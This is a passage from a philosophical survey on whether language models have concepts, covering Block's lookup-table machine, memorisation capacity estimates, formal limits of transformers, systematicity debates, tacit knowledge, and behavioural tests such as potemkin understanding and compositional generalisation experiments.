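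Even a model with states that represent the world might not have *our* concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the content of these states is partly or wholly alien, because models learn under pressures so unlike those that shaped human minds. For example, a route-finding model might have one state for bridges, tunnels and ferries, since all of them get cars across water, and no separate state for bridges. Its makers could know everything about its training data and rewards without knowing whether it groups things this way.

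## Arguments from architecture: lookup tables, computational limits and missing symbols

Engineers choose a model's architecture and size before they train it, and both limit what the model can become. A model with a trillion weights can store a limited amount of information, and one with a hundred layers can perform a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. A few conclusions from these limits are close to certain, but they are narrower than they may seem.

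### A machine with every answer on file

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse sensibly for an hour without thinking. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one party makes sense throughout. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Philosophers now call this machine *Blockhead*. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

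Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His example is also a problem for accounts on which having the concept BRIDGE is only a matter of answering questions about bridges correctly and drawing the right conclusions about them. Blockhead would have the concept on such an account, yet nothing in the machine marks two questions about bridges as being about the same kind of thing. Its entry for "Can a lorry cross a rope bridge?" has no connection with its entry for "Can a bus cross a rope bridge?", and a programmer could delete one without affecting the other.

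Block thought a machine could be intelligent without working the way people do. He imagined Martians who talk and act like us but have a quite different psychology, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claimed only that some ways of producing sensible answers don't count as intelligent. A sceptic could therefore argue that language models work in one of those ways. As Millière and Buckner point out, a model like GPT-4 probably learned from a large part of the internet, including conversations among hundreds of millions of people, and might produce many of its answers by retrieving similar text.

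### Counting the entries

A language model can't be a complete Blockhead, because it has nowhere to put the entries. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exactly 20 tokens long is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

and 20 tokens is only about a sentence. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. (A model's parameters are its weights.) At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 × 10¹² bits. There would be more than 10⁸¹ prompts for every bit.

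Morris and colleagues got their figure by training small models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has memorised them. The researchers calculated how many bits were needed to write down the data with the trained model's help, and subtracted this from the number needed without it. As they enlarged the dataset, the difference rose and then levelled off. They took the highest value as the model's capacity.

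These models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a trillion is a long extrapolation. A similar experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of transformers. Both experiments measured how much the models stored, and the models might have stored more with better training. But the counting argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. A parameter stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information, which is less than five times 3.6.

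A better objection is that almost all of the 10⁹⁴ prompts are gibberish, and a machine could give the same puzzled reply to all the gibberish. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Storing a yes or no for each would take nearly 300 times the capacity of the trillion-parameter model. A table of answers to single sentences might fit if far fewer of them made sense, but allowing a second question squares the number of entries. Block put the number of possible hour-long conversations of 100 sentences at 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Storing just one reply to each thing the interrogator might say would still require 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

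Block accepted that his machine might be physically impossible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so he needed only a logically possible counterexample. The count doesn't refute his argument, but it does show that no actual language model is the machine he described. A model produces an output for each of the 10⁹⁴ prompts but can't store a separate entry for each, so it must compute its outputs using parts shared among many prompts.

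### Memorised passages and shallow rules

The shared parts don't have to be concepts. Block himself suggested a smaller machine, with relatively few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it gave one of its stock replies about fathers, because "father" ranked above "everybody" in its list. When it found no keyword, it could return to something the person had said earlier or fall back on a generic reply.

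A similar rule for bridges might be to recommend another route whenever a message contains "bridge" and "closed". The rule would need almost no storage and cover an enormous number of messages. But it would also recommend a detour to someone who wrote that their dentist had closed a gap in their teeth with a bridge. A model with millions of more refined rules could do much better than ELIZA and still not have the concept BRIDGE.

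A model can also memorise a great deal without memorising everything. The trillion-parameter model's 3.6 × 10¹² bits are 450 gigabytes, enough for hundreds of thousands of books. Most of what people commonly say about bridges would fit easily. A model could answer common questions by reproducing memorised answers, and use shallow rules to match unfamiliar questions to familiar ones.

Millière and Buckner report that language models memorise some of their training text word for word but also produce text that does not appear in it. They distinguish the claim that models are Blockheads from the more sophisticated claim that models *interpolate*, meaning that they succeed on cases similar enough to their training examples and become unreliable elsewhere. Such a model might handle suspension bridges well but a bridge for squirrels poorly. The counting argument does not apply to this claim, because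 interpolation is itself a way of handling many prompts with shared parts.

Morris and colleagues' results on ordinary text show that models go beyond storing individual passages. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters learned from about 7 terabytes of text, but at 3.6 bits per parameter it could store only 3.6 gigabytes. Text can't be compressed two-thousandfold, so the model could not have stored all of it. When the researchers trained small models on increasing amounts of web text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. After that, they retained less about particular passages and became better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation is that a full model has to share information between passages.

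They also found that reproducing a passage is poor evidence that a model has memorised it. With enough training data, their models completed passages from the training set word for word about as often as unseen passages. However, the researchers had removed duplicates from their training data, whereas a commercial model's training data may contain many copies of a famous passage.

Morris and colleagues use *generalisation* to mean the information a model learns about text in general rather than about particular passages. This could include concepts, but also grammar, common phrases and rules like the one about closed bridges. Their measurements count bits and don't distinguish among these.

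### What transformers can't compute

*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys mathematical proofs about which problems transformers can and can't solve. Most of the proofs treat a transformer as a device that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. A standard problem is PARITY, in which the device should accept a string of zeros and ones if it contains an odd number of ones.

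The main source of the limits is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to do, but it doesn't add any layers, so the number of steps that can follow one another stays the same. Theorists compare transformers with circuits that have the same property. One class of problems, called TC⁰, contains those that circuits can solve under the following conditions:

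- The circuit's *depth*, which is the longest chain of operations from input to output, stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of operations grows no faster than some polynomial in the input's length, such as its square or cube.
- Each operation is AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, where MAJORITY checks whether at least half of its inputs are 1.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with ordinary attention can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it produces its answer immediately. They assumed that the precision of the model's numbers grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

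Deciding whether a sequence of rearrangements has put five cups back where they started is probably outside TC⁰. A very simple machine can do this by remembering the current order, one of only 120, and updating it after each move. A transformer that must answer immediately can't do it for sequences of every length if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. Most theorists believe it is, but nobody has proved it.

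Small changes in the assumptions can reverse a result. Michael Hahn proved that a transformer can't recognise PARITY if each attention mechanism takes information only from the highest-scoring position. David Chiang and Peter Cholak then constructed a transformer with ordinary attention that can recognise it, using suitable information about each symbol's position. But transformers that other researchers trained on PARITY failed to learn it even for strings of 2 to 50 symbols, so a proof that some weights solve a problem doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

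Letting the model write out intermediate steps makes a much bigger difference. Each token the model produces becomes part of its input, and the whole stack of layers runs again. In the cups example, the model could write down the order after every move, so it would only have to work out one move at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With unlimited steps and numbers of unlimited precision, they can compute anything a computer program can. So a limit on what a model can compute in one pass doesn't necessarily apply to a chatbot that writes out its reasoning first.

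| How the transformer works | What it can compute, according to the survey |
|---|---|
| Attention takes information from one position only, and the model answers immediately | Only problems in AC⁰, a class that is smaller than TC⁰ and excludes PARITY |
| Ordinary attention with limited precision, and the model answers immediately | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| The model first writes a polynomial number of steps | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
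| The model first writes as many steps as it likes, with unlimited precision | Anything that a computer program can compute |

Few of these results bear on ordinary concepts. For example, a model might have to say whether someone can drive between two given islands in a country of islands joined by bridges. If the number of islands is unlimited, this problem too probably lies outside TC⁰, in which case a model that answers immediately must get some large maps wrong. People can't solve large maps at a glance either. They trace the route with a finger, and nobody takes this as evidence that they lack the concept BRIDGE.

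The same is true of concepts that seem closer to the theorems. A child can know what an odd number is and still have to count the 1s on a page to tell whether there is an odd number of them. A limit on what a model can answer immediately would show that it lacks the concept ODD only if having the concept meant being able to apply it to inputs of any length without working anything out. None of the accounts of concept possession requires this.

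The theorems also concern strings of unlimited length, but every real model has a maximum input length, so the set of possible inputs is finite and many of the differences between the classes disappear. Strobl and colleagues reply that maximum lengths keep growing (GPT-4 Turbo could take 128,000 tokens) and that some of the predicted failures appear in practice on short strings. The theorems are therefore useful for predicting where models will make mistakes, but they don't test whether models have concepts.

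### Symbols that nobody built in

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about neural networks, which Millière and Buckner present as a dilemma, concerns concepts more directly. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", and people can understand an unlimited number of sentences they have never encountered. The classical explanation is that people think by manipulating symbols according to rules that depend on how the symbols are combined. A neural network has no such symbols or rules built in. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network either can't account for these features of thought or merely implements a system of symbols.

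If a language model falls under the first alternative, it doesn't meet the second of the five conditions, free recombination, and on most accounts it would lack concepts. The architecture only determines which computations are available, and training selects among them, so the fact that nobody put symbols into a transformer doesn't show that a trained model falls under the first alternative. Similarly, we can't tell whether a laptop will contain a spreadsheet after a year of use from the fact that it didn't contain one when new.

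According to the theorems about written-out steps, a transformer with enough steps can carry out any computer program, including programs that manipulate symbols, given the right setting of its weights. No argument from the architecture alone can therefore show that a transformer never works with symbols. Ordinary training may never find such a setting, but researchers have found circuits for binding values to variables, a basic operation on symbols, in transformers trained on artificial tasks.

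A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that people are systematic because of how their minds are built. In a classical system, the way symbols combine guarantees that anyone who can think one of the two thoughts about Jerry and Paul can think the other. A network that learned to recombine could have learned something else, so its architecture doesn't explain why it recombines. This is a reasonable objection to networks as a theory of the human mind, but it matters less for whether a particular model has concepts, because a thinker that became systematic through learning is still systematic. It is also unclear how much systematicity an architecture should guarantee, since human performance isn't perfectly systematic. Researchers disagree about whether a model should match an ideal symbolic system or actual people.

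The second alternative does not count against the view that models have concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn meant it as a criticism of people who hoped that neural networks would replace the theory that thought uses symbols, since a network that only implements symbols offers no rival theory. Fodor thought that concepts *are* symbols, and presumably human brains implement them with neurons. A language model that implemented a system of symbols would have the kind of internal structure that he thought concepts require, though its symbols would also have to be about something.

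The two alternatives may also not cover every case. A model could recombine systematically by adding and comparing vectors, with no part that looks much like a symbol. Whether this would still count as implementing a classical system depends partly on how strictly we define one. Behavioural tests of recombination can show how systematic a model is, but they can't settle which of these mechanisms explains the results.

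### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the architecture of language models to argue that they can have tacit knowledge. She takes her account of it from the philosopher Martin Davies, who wrote about neural networks in 1990. Davies placed tacit knowledge between two extremes. A system has *explicit* knowledge of a rule if it stores a statement of the rule and consults it. A system merely *conforms* to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, however it produces them. Blockhead, for example, conforms to many rules about bridges. A system has *tacit* knowledge of a rule if it doesn't store the rule as a statement but has an internal structure that makes it follow the rule.

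Budding illustrates this with a small imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It answers "Paris" to several differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower and "Berlin" to several about the Brandenburg Gate. Davies would require three things before crediting it with tacit knowledge:

1. *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs have meanings. Here they are about landmarks and cities.
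2. *Causal systematicity.* Inputs that belong together in meaning share a mechanism. One *causal common factor* produces "Paris" for all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower, and another produces "Berlin" for the prompts about the Brandenburg Gate.
3. *Syntactic structure.* The inputs that belong together also have some property in common that engages the shared mechanism. ("Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.)

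A network that had memorised each prompt separately could give the same answers as a causally systematic one, but it would fail the second requirement. Changing its mechanism for one prompt about the Eiffel Tower would not affect the others, whereas a single change in a causally systematic network would affect all of them.

Davies thought that networks that spread information across many units would fail the third requirement. Such a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee". If inputs about coffee don't all share a pattern, nothing can reliably engage the same mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical. The *embedding layer*, which gives each word its first vector, places words with similar meanings close together, and she argues that this is enough for the network to process similar inputs in similar ways.

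The reply depends less on architecture than it seems to. Every transformer has an embedding layer, but its vectors are random until training arranges them. The architecture allows the arrangement that Budding needs, but only examining a trained model can show whether training has produced it.

Davies's example is easier for a transformer than Budding suggests. A token's first vector is the same in every context, so the word shared by the two phrases about coffee starts with the same vector in both. But "the Eiffel Tower" and "the tallest landmark in Paris" refer to the same thing and start with mostly different vectors. Whether a model treats inputs alike because of what they mean depends on how it has learned to process the vectors after the embedding layer.

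For causal systematicity, Budding turns from architecture to experiments. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of the language model GPT-J so that it would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with a different city. The edit also changed the model's answers to many paraphrases of that prompt and left most unrelated answers alone. This is roughly what one would expect if the prompts about the Eiffel Tower shared a mechanism, and it is hard to explain if the model had memorised each prompt separately.

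Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and others changed answers unrelated to the edited fact. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing other places in the network could work about as well as editing the place where Meng's method had located the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model normally stores the fact, or that the fact is stored in a single place.

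Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense may not require concepts at all. English speakers follow grammatical rules that they couldn't state, and many lack the concepts needed to state them. Budding mentions this objection but sets it aside, because she wants to explain what models do, not decide whether "knowledge" is the best word for it. The objection matters a great deal to whether models have concepts. A causal common factor for prompts about the Eiffel Tower would help to unify varied instances, which is the first of the five conditions. But Evans thought that states of tacit knowledge typically serve one narrow purpose, whereas beliefs can serve many. A mechanism that only produced "Paris" whenever a prompt asked where the Eiffel Tower is would count as tacit knowledge on Davies's account, and a model could have it without being able to work out that someone standing under the tower is in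 France.

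## Behavioural tests of concept use

We can easily test whether a model can do more than say where the Eiffel Tower is by asking it whether someone standing under the tower needs euros to buy a coffee. Scientists have long had to study infants and animals through their behaviour, and *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, suggests that the same methods can be used to test AI. Behavioural tests also require no access to a model's weights, so anyone can run one on a commercial chatbot.

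### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. Anyone who can understand "Claire introduced Dan to Ed" can also understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". But Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that someone might react differently to the second sentence after an unpleasant experience with a man called Bill, even though their English is fine. Similarly, a wrong answer about bridges doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept BRIDGE, because something else may have caused the error.

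A right answer doesn't prove that the model has the concept, because systems that work differently can produce the same outputs. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, which could be "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bob", "Bob sees Ann" and "Bob sees Bob". One speaker might store the sentences as a list, while another might build them by combining separate symbols for Ann, Bob and seeing. Both would use all four correctly, so no test in this language could tell the speakers apart.

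No real model can be Blockhead, because a full list of answers is impossible in a larger language. But systems that work in many other ways could still give the same answers to every question in a finite test. A tester can choose questions that a system would be unlikely to get right without the concept, and remove obstacles that have nothing to do with the concept.

### Unit tests for concepts

Programmers write *unit tests* to check that one part of a program does what it should. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) wrote four unit tests based on Fodor's requirements for concepts and applied them to five networks that label pictures.

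Each picture showed ovals, rectangles or polygons arranged in a row, a column or a ring, with clean or fuzzy edges. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with a made-up name. A "dax", for example, was a row of ovals with clean edges.

Their test of *grounding* checked whether the labels depended on the right features of the pictures. The researchers generated pictures that differed in only one relevant property, so that changing ovals to rectangles, for instance, should change the correct label from "dax" to "blick". The networks labelled about 98% of these pictures correctly. In a harder version, colour was a misleading clue. Even when 99% of the daxes in training were red, for example, networks already trained on other images labelled 75% of pictures correctly when colour no longer helped, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

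Only this test was purely behavioural. To test *reuse*, Lovering and Pavlick trained a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a property from a network's activations. A probe trained to detect "vertical" in some classes could usually detect it in others. To test *modularity*, they deleted the information about one property, such as layout, and checked that probes could still detect the other two properties. The networks largely passed both tests.

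All five networks failed the test of *causality*. After the researchers deleted the information about layout, the networks should have been unable to distinguish classes that differed only in layout, but they still did so far better than chance. Lovering and Pavlick thought the networks might represent each whole class separately, and so recognise a dax without using their representation of "horizontal". The deletion method might also have missed some of the information. Lovering and Pavlick left the question open, and researchers have since developed better methods.

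The networks labelled nearly every picture correctly but gave no evidence of meeting Fodor's requirement that concepts act as causes. Lovering and Pavlick also tested 150 people, whose most common answer matched the intended label only 63% of the time. The people often confused clean edges with fuzzy ones, which were hard to see. These mistakes don't show that they lacked the concept FUZZY, just as mistaking a cat for a skunk doesn't show that someone lacks the concept CAT.

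### Defining a concept and applying it

GPT-4o once correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but failed to produce the rhymes when writing in it. When asked, it answered correctly that its words did not rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls such failures *potemkins*, after the fake villages with impressive façades.

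Their theory starts from the reason that exams work for people. Suppose an *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to every valid example and 0 to everything else, and that *f\** is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let *F* be the set of interpretations that people could have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* such that

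if *f* is in *F* and *f(x) = f\*(x)* for every *x* in *S*, then *f = f\**.

A person can answer all the questions in *S* correctly only if they understand the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers them all correctly but its interpretation is not *f\**. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people can't, they can pass an exam designed for people without understanding the material.

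Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model misapplied a concept it had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
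| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Construct a game with a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is double the error rate, so a score of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the results look worse, and halves the figures for all three tasks. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the scores for tasks on which guessing would be right half the time, so models did fail 40% of the generation and editing questions.

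The post's stronger objection is that the researchers never measured how often people make the same mistakes. Students memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not guarantee that even a person understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that they say no person who understood the concept would make. The examples show that some of the failures are strange, but not how often people fail in more ordinary ways. Lovering and Pavlick's networks looked more impressive when compared with a human score, and a human score might also change how 40% looks here.

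The theory also counts a model as misunderstanding a concept if it gets any example wrong, however difficult, so it doesn't allow for slips by someone who understands the concept. It treats a concept as a set of rules for sorting examples, which fits HAIKU and PARETO OPTIMALITY better than BRIDGE. If Millikan is right about the names of kinds, there may be no correct definition of "bridge" to compare with a model's use of the word.

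A second experiment avoids some of these problems by comparing models with themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. The average across models was 11%. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models don't just have concepts slightly different from ours. A model with a single state for bridges, tunnels and ferries would still be consistent about what belonged in the group.

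In a third experiment, models wrote and answered their own questions and then graded the answers. By the test's standard, they graded about 31% of the answers wrongly. In one example, Claude answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. This is correct, but Claude did not agree with it when grading. Counting generations takes several steps, and someone who knows what a cousin is can easily lose count. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a mistaken grade as a failure to understand, but in cases like this it could just as well be a failure of performance.

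### Where explaining and doing come apart

Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that models could explain perfectly how to compare two decimals but could not reliably compare 9.9 with 9.11. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes down a correct algorithm but doesn't follow it, although an external program can run it. Failures to carry out a procedure are weaker evidence against concept possession than failures to recognise an example, because a person who can explain long division but often gets the sums wrong still has the concept of division.

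The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are now old, and results from a related test suggest that stronger models have smaller gaps. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) reports results for 15 models on 400 descriptions of people's circumstances. Every model was worse at working out what the circumstances allowed people to do than at understanding the descriptions. The drop was 28 to 37% for the four weakest models, 12 to 13% for three of the strongest, and 5%, the smallest, for GPT-6.1-sol. The test compares understanding a situation with reasoning about it, rather than defining a concept with using it, so potemkins may not have become rarer at the same rate.

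The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what people in a story think with questions that require using that information, for example to predict what they will do. On one set of stories, models did between 21.0 and 71.9 percentage points worse on the second kind of question. On another set the difference was at most 8.5 points, and on a third Qwen did 7.3 points better on the second kind. Techniques such as prompting the models to work step by step closed part of the gap. Where such a prompt helps, the model's first answers understated its competence.

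In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann (2026) offer an explanation of why a model can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. They argue that a model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms, some much more reliable than others. They compare the model to a jury whose members change every morning. Each new group reads the notes on the table, some more carefully than others, and adds its own, until the jury has to deliver a single verdict. A person who can explain something can usually also diagnose faults in it and predict what it will do, but in a model a different mechanism may be responsible for each of these abilities.

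If this is right, a model's good definition of "haiku" is weak evidence that it can recognise one. A bad haiku is also weaker evidence than it may seem that the model doesn't know how to write one, because the model might contain a sound procedure that other mechanisms overrode.

### Tests of recombination

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to neural networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe Lake and Baroni's experiment and then look for conditions under which its result fails.

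Lake and Baroni used small made-up languages whose phrases stood for rows of coloured discs. For example, if "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a blue disc, and "dax blicket" three red discs, then "fep blicket" should mean three blue discs. In the main test, one word meant showing a disc three times, another meant putting a disc on each side of a different disc, and a third meant swapping the order of two parts of a phrase. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, and the task was to interpret a new phrase that combined it with these words.

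Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on many such languages. Each training item contained several translated phrases and one for the network to translate. During the test its weights stayed fixed, so it had to work out the rules of a new language from the examples in its input, as a chatbot can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt. Lake and Baroni called the method *meta-learning for compositionality* and reported that one version of their network was perfectly systematic. GPT-4 got 58% right, and people could do the task without any such training.

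Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that network on 100 new phrases in the same languages, trying each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. It interpreted 51 phrases correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. One difficult phrase had the form "A surround B after B thrice", where B is the new colour word. It differs by one word from "B surround B after B thrice", on which Lake and Baroni had reported success. The network gave the intended answer to this phrase in 46% of cases, and in 70% its answer fit at least one way of grouping the words. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 64% and 86%, although the order of the examples should make no difference. The new colour also affected the results. Without shuffling, the network gave the intended answer 62% of the time for green and 16% for yellow.

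Small changes to the rules caused complete failure. The training languages included only rules that produced two to eight discs. The network could learn a word for repeating a disc three times, but not a word for repeating it nine times or for showing it just once. Memory limits can't explain the failure to show a disc once, since that only requires copying it. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any rules that produced four discs, and these networks could not reliably learn to repeat something four times.

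Nobody has tested people on the new phrases and rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would do much better. It is hard to imagine someone who has learned words for "three times" and "five times" being baffled by one for "four times". Goodale and Mascarenhas also say that even a perfect score would not have given Fodor and Pylyshyn the explanation they asked for.

Lake and Baroni's network had learned only about coloured discs, so its failures are weak evidence about models trained on trillions of words. They are a better reason to be cautious about tests, because a network that passes a test of recombination may fail on a phrase that differs by one word from the one tested, and the researchers who designed the test may not notice.

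Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, give a more encouraging result. They trained networks to carry out commands such as "run twice and jump", for which the right output is RUN RUN JUMP. One verb never appeared in a certain part of the command during training but always appeared there in the test. The researchers measured how varied the verbs in the *other* part of the training commands were, using their entropy:

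H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is how often the verb *v* appears there. With eight verbs, H is 0 if the same verb always appears and 3 if all eight are equally common. A transformer and two other common kinds of network did better on the test as H rose, although none had recombination built in. A larger number of distinct training examples did not explain the improvement.

A failure to recombine may be due to too little variety in the training data rather than to a general limit of neural networks. Ordinary text uses most words in many different contexts, which should help language models. But Wold and colleagues tested familiar verbs in new places, while the worst failures that Goodale and Mascarenhas found involved new rules. A model that can use familiar verbs in new places could therefore still do badly when the rules are new.

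### The case for relying on behaviour

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that such failures matter much less than people suppose. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If we ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and answers it. We can observe this, as we can with a person.
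2. Mental capacities come in networks. For example, a thinker who can answer questions knows things, and a thinker who knows things has beliefs.
3. So ChatGPT has the other capacities in the network as well.

If Cappelen and Dever are right that a language model has beliefs, it also has concepts, since nobody can believe that Paris is the capital of France without having the concept of a capital. They say their argument does not presuppose functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. They treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, which is compatible with a mind being more than behaviour.

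Cappelen and Dever call it the *performance–existence fallacy* to infer from poor performance that something lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. Young children make things up, give irrelevant answers and sometimes walk away mid-conversation, but nobody doubts that they have minds. It would be unfair for aliens with perfect memories to conclude that we have no minds because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. They reply similarly to people who cite models' invented facts, failures of planning and fragile reasoning as evidence that models lack these capacities, since people have all these faults too.

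This is a good reply to someone who infers from a few silly answers that a model has no concepts at all, but it is less convincing about any particular concept. A child who calls every four-legged animal "doggy" certainly has a mind, but that doesn't show she has the concept DOG. Likewise, a model's failures with haikus can be evidence that it lacks HAIKU, even if it has many other concepts.

The second step of the argument is easier to challenge. Our evidence that answering, knowing and believing go together comes from people, and Queloz and Beckmann deny that we can assume the same of models. The results on potemkins give them some support. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the connections only have to hold for the most part. A model that correctly completes 60% of unfamiliar haikus can do something that would be very hard with a memorised definition alone.

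A sceptic can also reject the first step, since anyone who chatted with Blockhead would say that it understood them. But we would withdraw that description only after learning how Blockhead works. On this view, we are entitled to believe that a system understands us until we have a reason not to, and the arguments from training and architecture are not conclusive. This is probably the best case for relying on behaviour, and to answer it sceptics need to find a reason in the behaviour itself or in the model.

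### Contamination, brittleness and matching outputs

One such reason is *contamination*. A model may answer a test question correctly because its training data contained that question or something very similar. The web must contain thousands of definitions of a haiku, so a 94.2% success rate for definitions is about what we would expect from a model that had memorised them. Memorisation helps less when a model has to apply a concept to new material. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended, and made-up languages like Lake and Baroni's serve the same purpose. Neither precaution rules out shortcuts, because a model could still identify a sonnet it had never seen by counting its 14 lines.

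Researchers can look for shortcuts by changing something irrelevant to the concept. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a test of 11 older language models in which reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions could change the scores. Results that depend on such details are *brittle*, as the coloured-disc network's were because they depended on the order of its examples. If a model's answer about whether a lorry can cross a bridge changes with the driver's name, the model may still have the concept BRIDGE, but its earlier correct answers may have been partly luck.

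Stable results are better evidence, but only for cases like those in the test. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and wants to know whether to trust its diagnosis. The model's record on similar patients would help only if she could tell which patients are similar, and that depends on the cause of the disease, which she is trying to find out.

A different objection applies to models that behave much like people. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 trained further on more than ten million decisions that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts such decisions well, and its creators consider it a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) objects that this commits the *ascription fallacy*, inferring from matching performance that a machine works the way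 people do. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so we would expect it to do so whatever mechanism it used. Da Pelo and colleagues also gave other language models information about the structure of one of the experiments, without training them on it. These models matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

The objection is convincing against anyone who wants to use a language model as a theory of the human mind. It is weaker against Cappelen and Dever, because a system might have the concept BRIDGE without having it in the way we do. Block similarly thought that his Martians could be intelligent in a different way from us.

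### Which conditions behaviour can test

Behavioural tests can provide some evidence about all five conditions for having a concept, but they leave a different question open in each case.

| Condition | What a test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unifies varied instances | The model treats very different bridges alike, including new ones | Whether they share a mechanism |
| Recombines freely | It handles combinations that are unlikely to be in its training data | How far this extends, and what explains it |
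| Supports inference | It draws correct conclusions in unfamiliar cases | Whether it draws them for the right reason |
| Can be misapplied | It rejects its own earlier errors | What its states were supposed to track |
| Is about the world | Its answers depend on the right features of a picture | What its states refer to |

Behavioural tests work best for the recombination condition, because Evans defined it in terms of what a thinker is able to think. Peacocke requires a thinker who has the concept AND to make certain inferences because of their form, and behaviour is a poor guide to whether a model does this.

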